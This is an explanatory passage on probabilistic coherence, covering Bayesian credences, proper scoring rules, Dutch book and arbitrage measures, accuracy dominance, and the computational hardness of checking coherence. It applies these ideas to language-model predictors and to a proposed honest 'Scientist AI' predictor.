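# Epistemic consistency of probabilistic predictors: detecting and correcting incoherent forecasts during training

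## What it means for a predictor to contradict itself

A predictor is a system that receives a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Suppose a predictor gives "it will rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.6 and "it will not rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.5. Exactly one of the two statements will turn out true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. These add up to 1.1, so we know the forecasts are inconsistent before we see whether it rains.

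This predictor lacks coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea in the 1920s and 1930s as a standard for human opinion, partly by showing that a bettor can make a sure profit from anyone whose probabilities are incoherent (a "Dutch book"). Coherence matters for machines because people and programs now act on the probabilities that AI systems produce. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that gives a probability of 0.7 when asked whether a claim is supported and 0.6 when asked whether the same claim is not supported. A program that acts on any probability above 0.5 will accept or reject the claim depending on which question was asked.

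### Degrees of belief and the rules for them

Bayesians read the 0.6 as a degree of belief, or credence, which measures how strongly a person or system expects rain tomorrow on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). It cannot be a frequency, because tomorrow happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the rules for credences, called the probability axioms. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, no credence may be negative, the credences of the possibilities must add up to 1, and the credence of any statement must equal the total for the possibilities in which it is true.

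A second uncertainty is whether a cold front will arrive overnight. There are now four possible outcomes, and the middle column below shows one coherent way to divide credence among them.

| Tomorrow | Credence tonight | Credence after seeing rain |
|---|---|---|
| Front, rain | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Front, dry | 0.025 | 0 |
| No front, rain | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| No front, dry | 0.525 | 0 |

Everything else follows from that column. Rain gets 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.45, and the front gets 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25. The conditional probability of A given B, the probability of A on the supposition that B is true, is

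P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

So rain has probability 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.9 if the front arrives, and 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.3 if it does not. Weighting those two figures by the chance of each case gives back the overall probability of rain: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. The general form is the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where the sum runs over all the cases z.

The law exposes contradictions that are much harder to spot than the one about rain and no rain. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.25 for the front, 0.9 for rain given the front, and 0.3 for rain without it, but returns 0.6 when asked directly about rain. Each number is reasonable by itself and any two are consistent, but the four together are incoherent because the first three imply that the probability of rain is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45.

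Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and tells a reasoner how to learn from evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

If it is raining the next morning and nobody has looked at a weather map, the credence in the front rises from its prior of 0.25 to a posterior of 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the same result by setting the outcomes without rain to zero and scaling the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. An incoherent predictor that divides by its direct answer of 0.6 instead of 0.45 gets 0.375 for the front and 0.375 for no front. These sum to 0.75 instead of 1, so its contradictory probabilities for rain have made its probabilities for the front contradictory too.

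The front in this story is a latent statement, meaning that the data don't record whether it is true and the predictor must infer this from what they do record. Conditioning a prior on a whole dataset, rather than on one wet morning, gives the Bayesian posterior.

### Scores and training

Once tomorrow has come, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The two most common rules, with lower numbers better, are

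Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −log p(y)

In the Brier score, p is the probability given to the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the log score, p(y) is the probability given to the outcome that happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the Brier score to a 1950 paper on how to score forecasters so that they could not gain by being dishonest.

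The solution was a "proper" scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. For example, a forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.6 and who reports p expects a Brier score of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p². This simplifies to (p − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is lowest at p = 0.6. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of absolute error, |p − y|. Its expected value for the same forecaster is 0.6 − 0.2p, so the forecaster does best by reporting that rain is certain.

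The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives probability 0.01 to an event that then happens, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log score is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. When outcomes follow a distribution q, reporting p instead of q worsens the expected log score by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p. This divergence is the average of log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

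Developers also use proper scores to train neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its developers choose a loss, which measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. When the output is a probability, the loss is usually the average log score. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the expected value of a strictly proper score is lowest exactly when the model's distribution equals the one that generated the data. Minimising the average score should therefore recover that distribution, given enough data and a model flexible enough to represent it.

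A predictor that reached this minimum on questions about rain and on questions about no rain would be coherent, because its answers would match the true frequencies, which sum to one. Real training stops short of the minimum. The loss scores each question separately and has no term comparing the answer about rain with the answer about no rain, so the remaining errors can leave the two probabilities summing to more or less than one.

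### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Coherence is different from both calibration and accuracy. People who evaluate forecasts usually ask about calibration, which Dawid (1982) defines by example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: of all the events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent should happen in the long run. Accuracy is how close each forecast is to what actually happens, and a proper score measures it.

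A forecaster in a desert town where it rains one day in twenty could give rain a probability of 0.95 and no rain 0.05 every evening. His forecasts would be coherent but very inaccurate, with an average Brier score of about 0.86, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always said 0.5. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, and this forecaster does expect 95 percent of the coming days to be wet. But the theorem only concerns what forecasters expect of themselves, and doesn't guarantee that their forecasts will match the weather.

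The opposite failure is to be calibrated but contradictory. Suppose a predictor answers two questions about each of twenty days, ten of them wet. When asked whether it will rain, it always gives 0.5, which is calibrated because half the days are wet. When asked whether the day will stay dry, it gives 0.8 for ten days, eight of which are dry, and 0.2 for the other ten, two of which are dry. These answers are also calibrated, and the predictor stays calibrated when the two sets are pooled. But its two probabilities for each day should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.3 on half the days and 0.7 on the rest.

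The average Brier score is 0.16 on the questions about dry days and 0.25 on the questions about rain. The predictor used information about the weather when the question was worded in terms of dry days but not when it was worded in terms of rain. A calibration report would not have revealed this.

Calibration checks can reveal some contradictions. If the two answers had added up to 1.1 on all twenty days, at least one list would have been miscalibrated, because exactly one of the two statements comes true each day. Li and colleagues make the general point that a steady bias in one direction shows up in calibration, while inconsistencies that vary from item to item average out.

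Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) take this criticism further in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. If a model gets 60 percent of a test right, assigning 0.6 to every answer gives a calibration error of zero, although the number carries no information about any particular question. Any competing answer would also be assigned 0.6, so the probabilities of two mutually exclusive answers would sum to 1.2. The zero error is also specific to that set of questions, and the same numbers are badly calibrated on the subset the model got wrong.

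A predictor can be coherent without being informative. Li and colleagues, who worked with questions that have three possible labels, point out that a system could give a probability of 1/3 to every "is it this label?" and 2/3 to every "is it not this label?". It would satisfy every identity they test and convey nothing about the item.

### Why a language model has no built-in coherence

A language model is a neural network whose basic training consists of predicting the next token, roughly the next word, in a very large collection of text. The loss is the log score, which is proper, but this training does not guarantee coherence because its target is the distribution of what people write. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that the training text contradicts itself, so we should expect a model that captures it faithfully to contradict itself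 too. They argue that humans differ because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. They think it becomes reasonable to demand coherence from a model once developers train it further to give truthful answers. The model may still fail to meet that demand.

The model only assigns probabilities to tokens, so a probability for a whole statement has to be obtained some other way. One can ask the model to write a number. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it "is it the case that it will rain tomorrow?", adding up the probability of every way of assenting, and dividing by the total for assenting and dissenting together. If "yes" and its variants get 0.54, "no" and its variants get 0.36, and evasive answers get the rest, the model's credence in rain is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.

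The probabilities of assent and dissent for that one question are always consistent, because they come from a single distribution and add up to 1 after the division. But "is it the case that it will not rain tomorrow?" is a different input, so the model computes a new distribution for it, and the result may well be 0.5. The same parameters produce both answers, which tends to keep them roughly consistent. However, no step in the computation compares them, and when the questions arrive in separate calls, the model produces each answer without access to the other.

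The strongest models now rarely contradict themselves as plainly as in the rain example. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven recent models almost always pass simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. But when the models had to reason through something unstated, such as whether a news source is careful, several broke the law of total probability, as the cold-front forecast does.

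### Why anyone looks for contradictions

Incoherence can be measured without knowing the right answers. This is useful because a forecast about 2035 cannot be scored until 2035, and the truth of many latent statements will never be known. Incoherence also gives a lower bound on the error. If the right probability of rain is p, the right probability of no rain is 1 − p, so answers of 0.6 and 0.5 must miss these two targets by at least 0.1 in total. Potash uses the same reasoning to treat a violation of the law of total probability as a lower bound on combined error. A large contradiction proves that some answer is off, without identifying which, but the absence of a contradiction does not prove that the answers are accurate, as the desert forecaster shows.

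Interest also comes from AI safety. Some researchers worry that systems rewarded for results during training will develop goals nobody intended, and they would prefer a powerful AI that only predicts and has no preferences about what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training would work by removing inconsistencies, and would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

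A posterior is a single distribution, so a predictor that contradicts itself cannot have reached it. Removing the contradiction does not guarantee that the predictor will reach it. The rain forecast is coherent at 0.6 and 0.4, at 0.5 and 0.5, and at 0.01 and 0.99, so choosing among them requires something other than coherence. More data alone does not settle the choice, because what the data imply depends on the prior. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an observer has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Depending on which coherent prior the observer started with, these observations can make it more or less probable that the next raven will be black.

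## Theory: coherent probabilities and the bets that expose incoherent ones

Many different forecasts of rain are coherent, and many others are not. In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used bets to tell them apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already mentioned the idea in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability".

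Every probability is treated as a price. If a predictor gives rain a probability of 0.6, a bettor may buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The bettor may also scale the price and the payout, called the stake, by the same factor.

If a predictor assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, the tickets on the two outcomes are priced at 1.10 together, but exactly one will pay out, and it pays 1. A bettor should therefore sell both. The table shows the profit from selling half a ticket of each kind, for a total stake of one unit.

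| Bettor's profit | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Sells half a ticket on rain for 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sells half a ticket on no rain for 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These two bets are a Dutch book. De Finetti's theorem concerns any finite list of events E₁, …, Eₙ to which a predictor gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Some probability distribution gives every event Eᵢ the probability pᵢ if and only if no Dutch book exists at those prices.

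The "only if" half means that a coherent forecaster is safe from every possible combination of bets. The "if" half makes the theorem useful as a test. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a search for Dutch books finds none, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. Checking particular rules one at a time, such as the rule for negations, does not guarantee this.

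### Why the bets exist

The proof is geometric. Each possible world is represented as a list of ones and zeros that records which statements are true in it. With "rain" first and "no rain" second, the two possible worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A coherent forecast is an average of these worlds, weighted by their probabilities. All such averages form the convex hull of the worlds, which here is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The forecast (0.6, 0.5) lies just off that segment.

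*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) shows how the gap between the forecast and the hull supplies the bets. Let c be the coherent forecast closest to p, and let the stakes be b = c − p, where a negative stake is a bet against the statement. The bettor's profit in world w is

b · (w − p) = b · (w − c) + b · (c − p).

The last term is the squared distance from p to c, which is positive because p is outside the hull. The term before it cannot be negative. If it were, a small step from c towards w would stay inside the hull and be closer to p, but c is already the closest point. So the bettor's profit in every world is at least the squared distance. For the rain forecast, c is (0.55, 0.45) and both stakes are −0.05, which guarantees a profit of 0.005. Multiplying the stakes by ten gives the two half-unit bets in the table.

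Conversely, if p is coherent, it is a weighted average of the worlds. With the same weights, the bettor's profits have an average of b · (p − p) = 0, so they cannot all be positive.

### The largest guaranteed profit

To turn the test into a measurement, one looks for the most profitable Dutch book. The bettor could double any profit by doubling the bets, so the total stake needs a cap. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, who apply the measure to forecasts of stock returns, define the arbitrage profit as

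ℓ(p) = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 otherwise. The sum is the bettor's profit in world j, the minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst world, and the maximum is taken over all ways of dividing one unit of stake. The task is to maximize the guaranteed profit t while keeping it no greater than the profit in any world. This is a linear program, because the goal and the constraints are all linear. Computers can solve it in time polynomial in the number of events and worlds, although each added event can double the number of worlds.

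Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is

ℓ(p) = min over π of max over i of |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ − pᵢ|,

where π is a probability distribution over the worlds and the sum is the probability that π gives to event i. The dual searches the coherent forecasts for the one that keeps the largest single correction to the predictor's answers as small as possible. The size of that correction equals the arbitrage profit.

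This follows from a game in which a bettor places bets and an opponent, having seen them, chooses the world. The opponent gains nothing by choosing a distribution over worlds instead, because the bettor's average profit is never below the smallest profit in any one world. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose the distribution first. A bettor who knows that distribution will put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability, and expects to win that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest difference between price and probability as small as possible.

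For the rain forecast, a coherent pair has the form (q, 1 − q), and the corrections are |q − 0.6| and |q − 0.5|. The larger correction is smallest at q = 0.55, where both are 0.05, which confirms that the bets in the table are the best available.

Because the total stake is capped, the guaranteed profit depends on the number of bets required as well as the size of the inconsistency. Suppose a predictor gives 0.225 to "front and rain", 0.225 to "rain without a front", and 0.6 to "rain". The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.15. A bettor profits by buying the first two tickets and selling the third, with a third of a unit on each, so the guaranteed profit is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05. The contradiction between rain and no rain was smaller, at 0.1, but yielded the same profit because exploiting it took two bets instead of three.

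### Incoherent forecasts are needlessly inaccurate

De Finetti also proved a theorem that supports coherence without relying on bets. For every incoherent forecast, there is another forecast with a lower total squared error in every possible world. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used this kind of result to defend coherence, arguing that it matters to anyone who wants accurate beliefs, whether or not they gamble.

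Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version for a forecaster's total score over a finite list of events, under any continuous and strictly proper scoring rule. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a strictly better total in every possible world, and no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every world. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that this condition cannot be weakened further.

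The rain forecast illustrates the theorem. If it rains, the answers 0.6 and 0.5 have a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, and the coherent answers 0.55 and 0.45 have a total of 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. If it stays dry, the totals are 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 for the original answers and 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 for the coherent ones. The coherent answers have a total error 0.005 lower in both cases.

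That figure is again the squared distance between the two forecasts, and the reason is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. For every world w,

|w − p|² ≥ |w − c|² + |c − p|²,

so replacing p with the closest coherent forecast c lowers the squared error by at least the squared distance between them. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence. This is the extra penalty a forecaster would expect from reporting p if c were right, and for the log score it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The closest coherent forecast shifts slightly with the choice of rule. Under the log score it is about 0.5505 and 0.4495 for the rain example, and the total score improves by about 0.010 whether or not it rains.

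The guarantee applies to the total squared error, not to the error on each question. If it rains, lowering the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.55 increases the squared error on that question from 0.16 to 0.2025, but the error on the other question falls by more, from 0.25 to 0.2025. The theorem also does not rank every coherent forecast above every incoherent one. On a dry day, the desert forecaster, who gives rain a probability of 0.95, has a total squared error of 1.805, about three times that of the incoherent predictor.

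### Changing probabilities over time

So far, all the probabilities belong to a single moment. A forecaster could be coherent both today and tomorrow but still revise his probabilities absurdly overnight. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking was the first to point out, in 1967, that no betting strategy based on the new probabilities alone can detect such a revision.

The philosopher David Lewis found a strategy of betting at two times, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose a forecaster tonight assigns probability 0.25 to the cold front, 0.45 to rain, and 0.225 to both. If he wakes up to rain, Bayes' rule requires him to raise the front's probability to 0.5, but he plans to raise it only to 0.375. Tonight the bettor sells him three tickets at prices the forecaster considers fair.

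| Ticket | Price | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Front and rain | 0.225 | 1 |
| No rain | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 0.05625 | 0.125 |

The forecaster pays 0.55625 in total. If it stays dry, he collects 0.5 on the second ticket and nothing on the others. If it rains, he collects 0.125 on the third, and the bettor buys a ticket on the front from him at his new price of 0.375. What he owes on the ticket he has just sold cancels whatever he wins on "front and rain", so he is left with 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5. Either way he has lost 0.05625. The general formula for the loss is

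(P(A | E) − P′(A)) × P(E),

where P′(A) is the probability he plans to give A after learning E. If he plans to raise his probability too far instead of too little, the bettor reverses every bet.

The same mistake shows up as a predictable drift in his opinion. Suppose exactly one of E₁, …, Eₘ will turn out to be true, and let Pᵢ(A) be the probability a forecaster plans to give A after learning Eᵢ. The martingale property is

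P(A) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) Pᵢ(A).

If a forecaster expects tomorrow's evidence to make him more confident on average, he should already be more confident. His current probability should equal the average of his possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Bayes' rule satisfies this property. It gives the front a probability of 0.5 after rain and 0.025 / 0.55, or about 0.045, after a dry night. The weighted average is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.045 = 0.25, which is the current probability. If the forecaster instead gives 0.375 after rain and the correct 0.045 after a dry night, his average is about 0.194. The bettor wins the difference of 0.056.

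But two mistakes can cancel out. If he also gave the front 0.148 after a dry night, his average would return to 0.25 even though both updates would be wrong. To detect the errors, we have to check more statements. His probability for "front and rain" would be 0.375 after rain and 0 after a dry night, which averages 0.169, but tonight he gives it 0.225. If the property holds for every statement and the forecaster is always certain of what he has learned, he must be following Bayes' rule. This is because all but one term of the sum for the statement "A and Eᵢ" are zero, so P(A and Eᵢ) = P(Eᵢ) Pᵢ(A), and Pᵢ(A) must be the conditional probability of A given Eᵢ.

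The argument for updating is weaker than the argument for coherence at a single time. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen noted that the bettor must know tonight how the forecaster plans to update, because the price of the third ticket depends on it. A forecaster who has no plan and arrives at 0.375 in the morning cannot lose to this strategy. This weakness would matter less for a trained neural network, because once training ends its parameters fix how it will respond to each piece of evidence.

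The martingale property also has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes William Talbott's example of a woman who is nearly certain she ate spaghetti last night. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten and knows that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner, so she expects to give it a probability of 0.1 by then, but she has no reason to lower her probability today. The property applies only to reasoners who expect to gain information without losing any or having their judgement impaired. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a stricter test, which counts a set of bets as revealing incoherence only if it would lose under any interpretation of the claims. The arguments for the probability axioms pass this test. The argument for van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which people should defer to their own future opinions, fails it, and the case of Bayesian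 updating remains open.

### Objections to the betting argument

The obvious objection to all these arguments is that nobody has to bet. An incoherent person can refuse the bets, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit him. He might even profit, because switching sides on every bet in a Dutch book turns his guaranteed loss into a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the reversed set of bets a "Czech book". The Dutch book argument also assumes that anyone who finds two bets fair separately will find them fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both.

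Ramsey's remarks suggest a reply. He thought that the choices of someone with incoherent beliefs would depend on how the options were described, and the bookmaker merely exploits this. In the rain example, a ticket on rain pays the same as holding one unit of money and owing someone a ticket on no rain. The predictor's answers are contradictory, whether or not anyone trades on them, because they value the ticket at 0.6 and the equivalent package at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

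Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, tried to remove actual betting from the argument by claiming only that a person's beliefs justify certain bets as fair, even if the person would never place them. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this still relies on preferences, because beliefs alone do not determine what a bet is worth. She concludes that the argument reveals a defect in how someone evaluates options, provided their degrees of belief guide those evaluations in the standard way.

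Much of this dispute is about whether incoherent people are irrational, but arbitrage profit can measure incoherence whatever the answer. Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only as a measure, and note that nobody can trade on the forecasts they study. The dual of this profit is a distance between two sets of probabilities and involves no money. Accuracy dominance doesn't involve bets either.

### Approximate coherence

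The objection that full coherence is unattainable is harder to dismiss. A coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. Someone who is unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard that it was proved is incoherent by this standard, although her uncertainty seems reasonable. If nobody can reach full coherence, it isn't obvious why anyone should want to get closer to it.

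The philosopher Julia Staffel answers that a reasoner who moves towards coherence in the right way gains some of the benefit at every step. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, showed that certain ways of reducing incoherence, including moving straight towards the closest coherent forecast, always improve accuracy for suitable pairs of incoherence and accuracy measures. Halfway there, the rain forecast becomes 0.575 and 0.475, and its total squared error is 0.40625 if it rains and 0.60625 if it does not, both lower than before the move.

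Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proved that moving a forecast to the closest one that satisfies only some of the rules of probability still lowers its total squared error in every possible world. He concludes that a penalty for incoherence need not conflict with a proper score at the optimum. The proof covers direct edits to the probabilities, but training changes a network's parameters, which can alter many answers at once. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that each training step will improve accuracy.

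A repair can remove all of the incoherence and still make the forecast less accurate, depending on its direction and on the distance measure used to choose it. Suppose the predictor also gives a probability of 0.3 to an unrelated statement, that a certain train will be late. The arbitrage profit is still 0.05. The dual allows corrections of up to 0.05 to every answer, so 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 is one of the closest coherent forecasts by that measure, even though the train's probability had no reason to change. If it rains and the train is on time, this repair raises the total squared error from 0.50 to 0.5275. Choosing the closest coherent forecast by squared distance avoids the problem because it leaves the train's probability at 0.3.

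Correcting an incoherent forecast in a way that guarantees better accuracy may still be the wrong choice for someone with evidence that favors a different forecast. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, yet assigns probability 0.2 to both heads and tails. A bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.3 per unit of stake against him. The closest coherent forecast is 0.5 for each, which removes the guaranteed loss and lowers his total squared error from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. But his evidence supports 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. That forecast has a larger error than his original one if the coin lands heads (1.28) and a much smaller one if it lands tails (0.08). Given the known chance of heads, its expected error is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the closest coherent forecast.

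Konek shows that the repair to 0.5 can also harm Joshua's decisions. Suppose he must choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At the true chances, their expected values are 3.8 and 4.6, and the second is better whenever the probability of heads is below 1/3. Joshua chooses correctly if he uses his original probability for heads, but wrongly if he uses his original probability for tails. After he moves both to 0.5, he chooses wrongly either way.

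Konek concludes that vulnerability to Dutch books is a sign of a defect but a poor measure of how well someone's probabilities guide action. Similarly, one incoherent forecast can be less incoherent than another without either being more accurate in every world. Molinari shows that, for the measures De Bona and Staffel use, the less incoherent forecast misses out on a smaller amount of guaranteed accuracy. He leaves open whether this makes it the better forecast.

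### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems gives a reason to prefer one coherent forecast over another. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. His probabilities are coherent for any set of events, so no bettor can make a guaranteed profit from him, although almost any bettor would expect to make a large one. Andrews therefore proposes adding arbitrage profit to other training signals, not replacing them with it.

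The arbitrage profit also depends on which events the predictor is asked about. If the only question is whether it will rain and the predictor answers 0.6, the profit is zero. If it is also asked about no rain and answers 0.5, the profit rises to 0.05. Adding a question can never reduce the profit, because the bettor can decline to bet on it. A profit of zero therefore shows only that the predictor is coherent on the questions asked.

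## Theory: coherence for reasoners with limited computing power

No person or computer can be fully coherent once the questions include mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A coherent predictor never gives a statement a lower probability than something that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the predictor must give it a probability of 0. The sensible answer for anyone who has not calculated the digit is 0.1, which is incoherent whether the claim is true or false.

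Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for this demand for certainty about every logical truth, proved or not. A bettor who has calculated the digit can make a Dutch book against the answer 0.1 with one ticket, buying it if the digit is a 7 and selling it otherwise. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the standard implausibly strong, since a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person does not.

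Standard probability theory doesn't explain how a reasoner can learn by calculating. Bayes' rule describes how to update on an observation that thought alone couldn't reveal, such as how a coin landed. A reasoner with limited computing power can learn a digit of π by calculating it, but a coherent predictor can't, because coherence requires it to assign probability 1 to the correct digit from the start.

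In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz cautions that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we can't directly observe that people give some mathematical truths a credence below 1. We have to infer it from ordinary behavior, such as when someone says she is more confident that the 12th digit of π is above 3 than below it, or complains about her change when she has miscounted it. There is less room for interpretation when a predictor outputs a probability of 0.1 for a mathematical truth.

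### Gaifman's conditions and Hacking's weaker standard

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman formalised coherence for all the sentences of a formal language at once. Given a set of axioms, the probabilities must meet three conditions:

- If the axioms prove A, then P(A) = 1.
- If the axioms disprove A, then P(A) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

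Probabilities that meet these conditions come from a single distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove can have probabilities between 0 and 1. But the conditions depend on what the axioms can prove, whether or not anyone has found the proof, and no algorithm can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether the axioms prove it.

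Ian Hacking proposed a more modest standard in 1967, under which a logical fact constrains a reasoner's probabilities only once the reasoner knows it. In terms of bets, the list of possible worlds includes every world the reasoner has not ruled out. Before the calculation, the list includes a world where the digit is 7 and one where it isn't, so probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are coherent. The calculation removes one of these worlds, so the probabilities must change.

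Real people can meet Hacking's standard, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before someone has a proof. Someone who has not calculated the digit could give 7 a probability of 0.99 or 0.1 and satisfy the standard either way.

### Why coherence is hard to check

Computing the arbitrage profit can be difficult even without advanced mathematics, because the linear program has to include every possible world. If n statements are independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. Ten statements give 1,024 worlds, fifty give about 10¹⁵, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

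Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. The input is a list of statements, each built from n simple ones with "and", "or" and "not", and a probability for each statement. The task is to decide whether some distribution over the 2ⁿ worlds matches all the probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, such a distribution exists if and only if the probabilities allow no Dutch book.

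A small example uses numbers from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. Suppose a predictor gives the following answers:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A cold front arrives | 0.8 |
| It rains | 0.3 |
| Either no front arrives or it rains | 0.6 |

The probability that the front arrives without rain must be at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The last statement is false exactly when this happens, so its probability can be at most 0.5, and the answers are incoherent.

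With many statements, there may be no such shortcut. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone given the right evidence can check a "yes" answer quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for finding the answer. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way.

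If the probabilities of m statements are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 worlds fits them. A list of at most 51 worlds and their probabilities is therefore enough to prove that the probabilities of fifty statements are coherent, but finding the right worlds may be very hard. When all the stated probabilities are 1, checking coherence becomes satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of statements can all be true together.

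Georgakopoulos and colleagues also proved that the problem remains NP-complete when no statement combines more than two simple ones, although ordinary satisfiability is easy in that case. Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. For each point, it assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the statements "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". It assigns a probability of 1 to the statements that a point does not have two colours and that two linked points do not share one. If a valid colouring exists, rotating its colours gives three valid colourings, and giving each a probability of 1/3 matches all the assigned probabilities. Conversely, if any distribution matches them, every world with positive probability is a valid colouring. A fast test for coherence would therefore also quickly determine whether a valid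 colouring exists.

Checking coherence takes polynomial time if each statement combines at most two simple ones and the links between the simple statements form a tree. For harder cases, *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) reports that most programs rely on linear programming techniques such as column generation. Column generation starts with a few worlds and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the fit. This avoids writing out all 2ⁿ worlds, but each search can itself be hard.

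To confirm that a set of bets is a Dutch book, a bettor must find the world in which the bets do worst, which is also an NP-complete problem in general. So a predictor could be incoherent even if no bettor can find the bets that prove it.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues turned this limitation into a standard of rationality. They keep the bets but consider only bettors whose computing time is limited.

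The theory uses a market that opens once a day and offers a share in every sentence of a formal language. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true, and its price on day n is the predictor's probability for that sentence on that day. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems over time. A world is plausible on a given day if the theorems published so far do not rule it out by simple reasoning with "and", "or" and "not".

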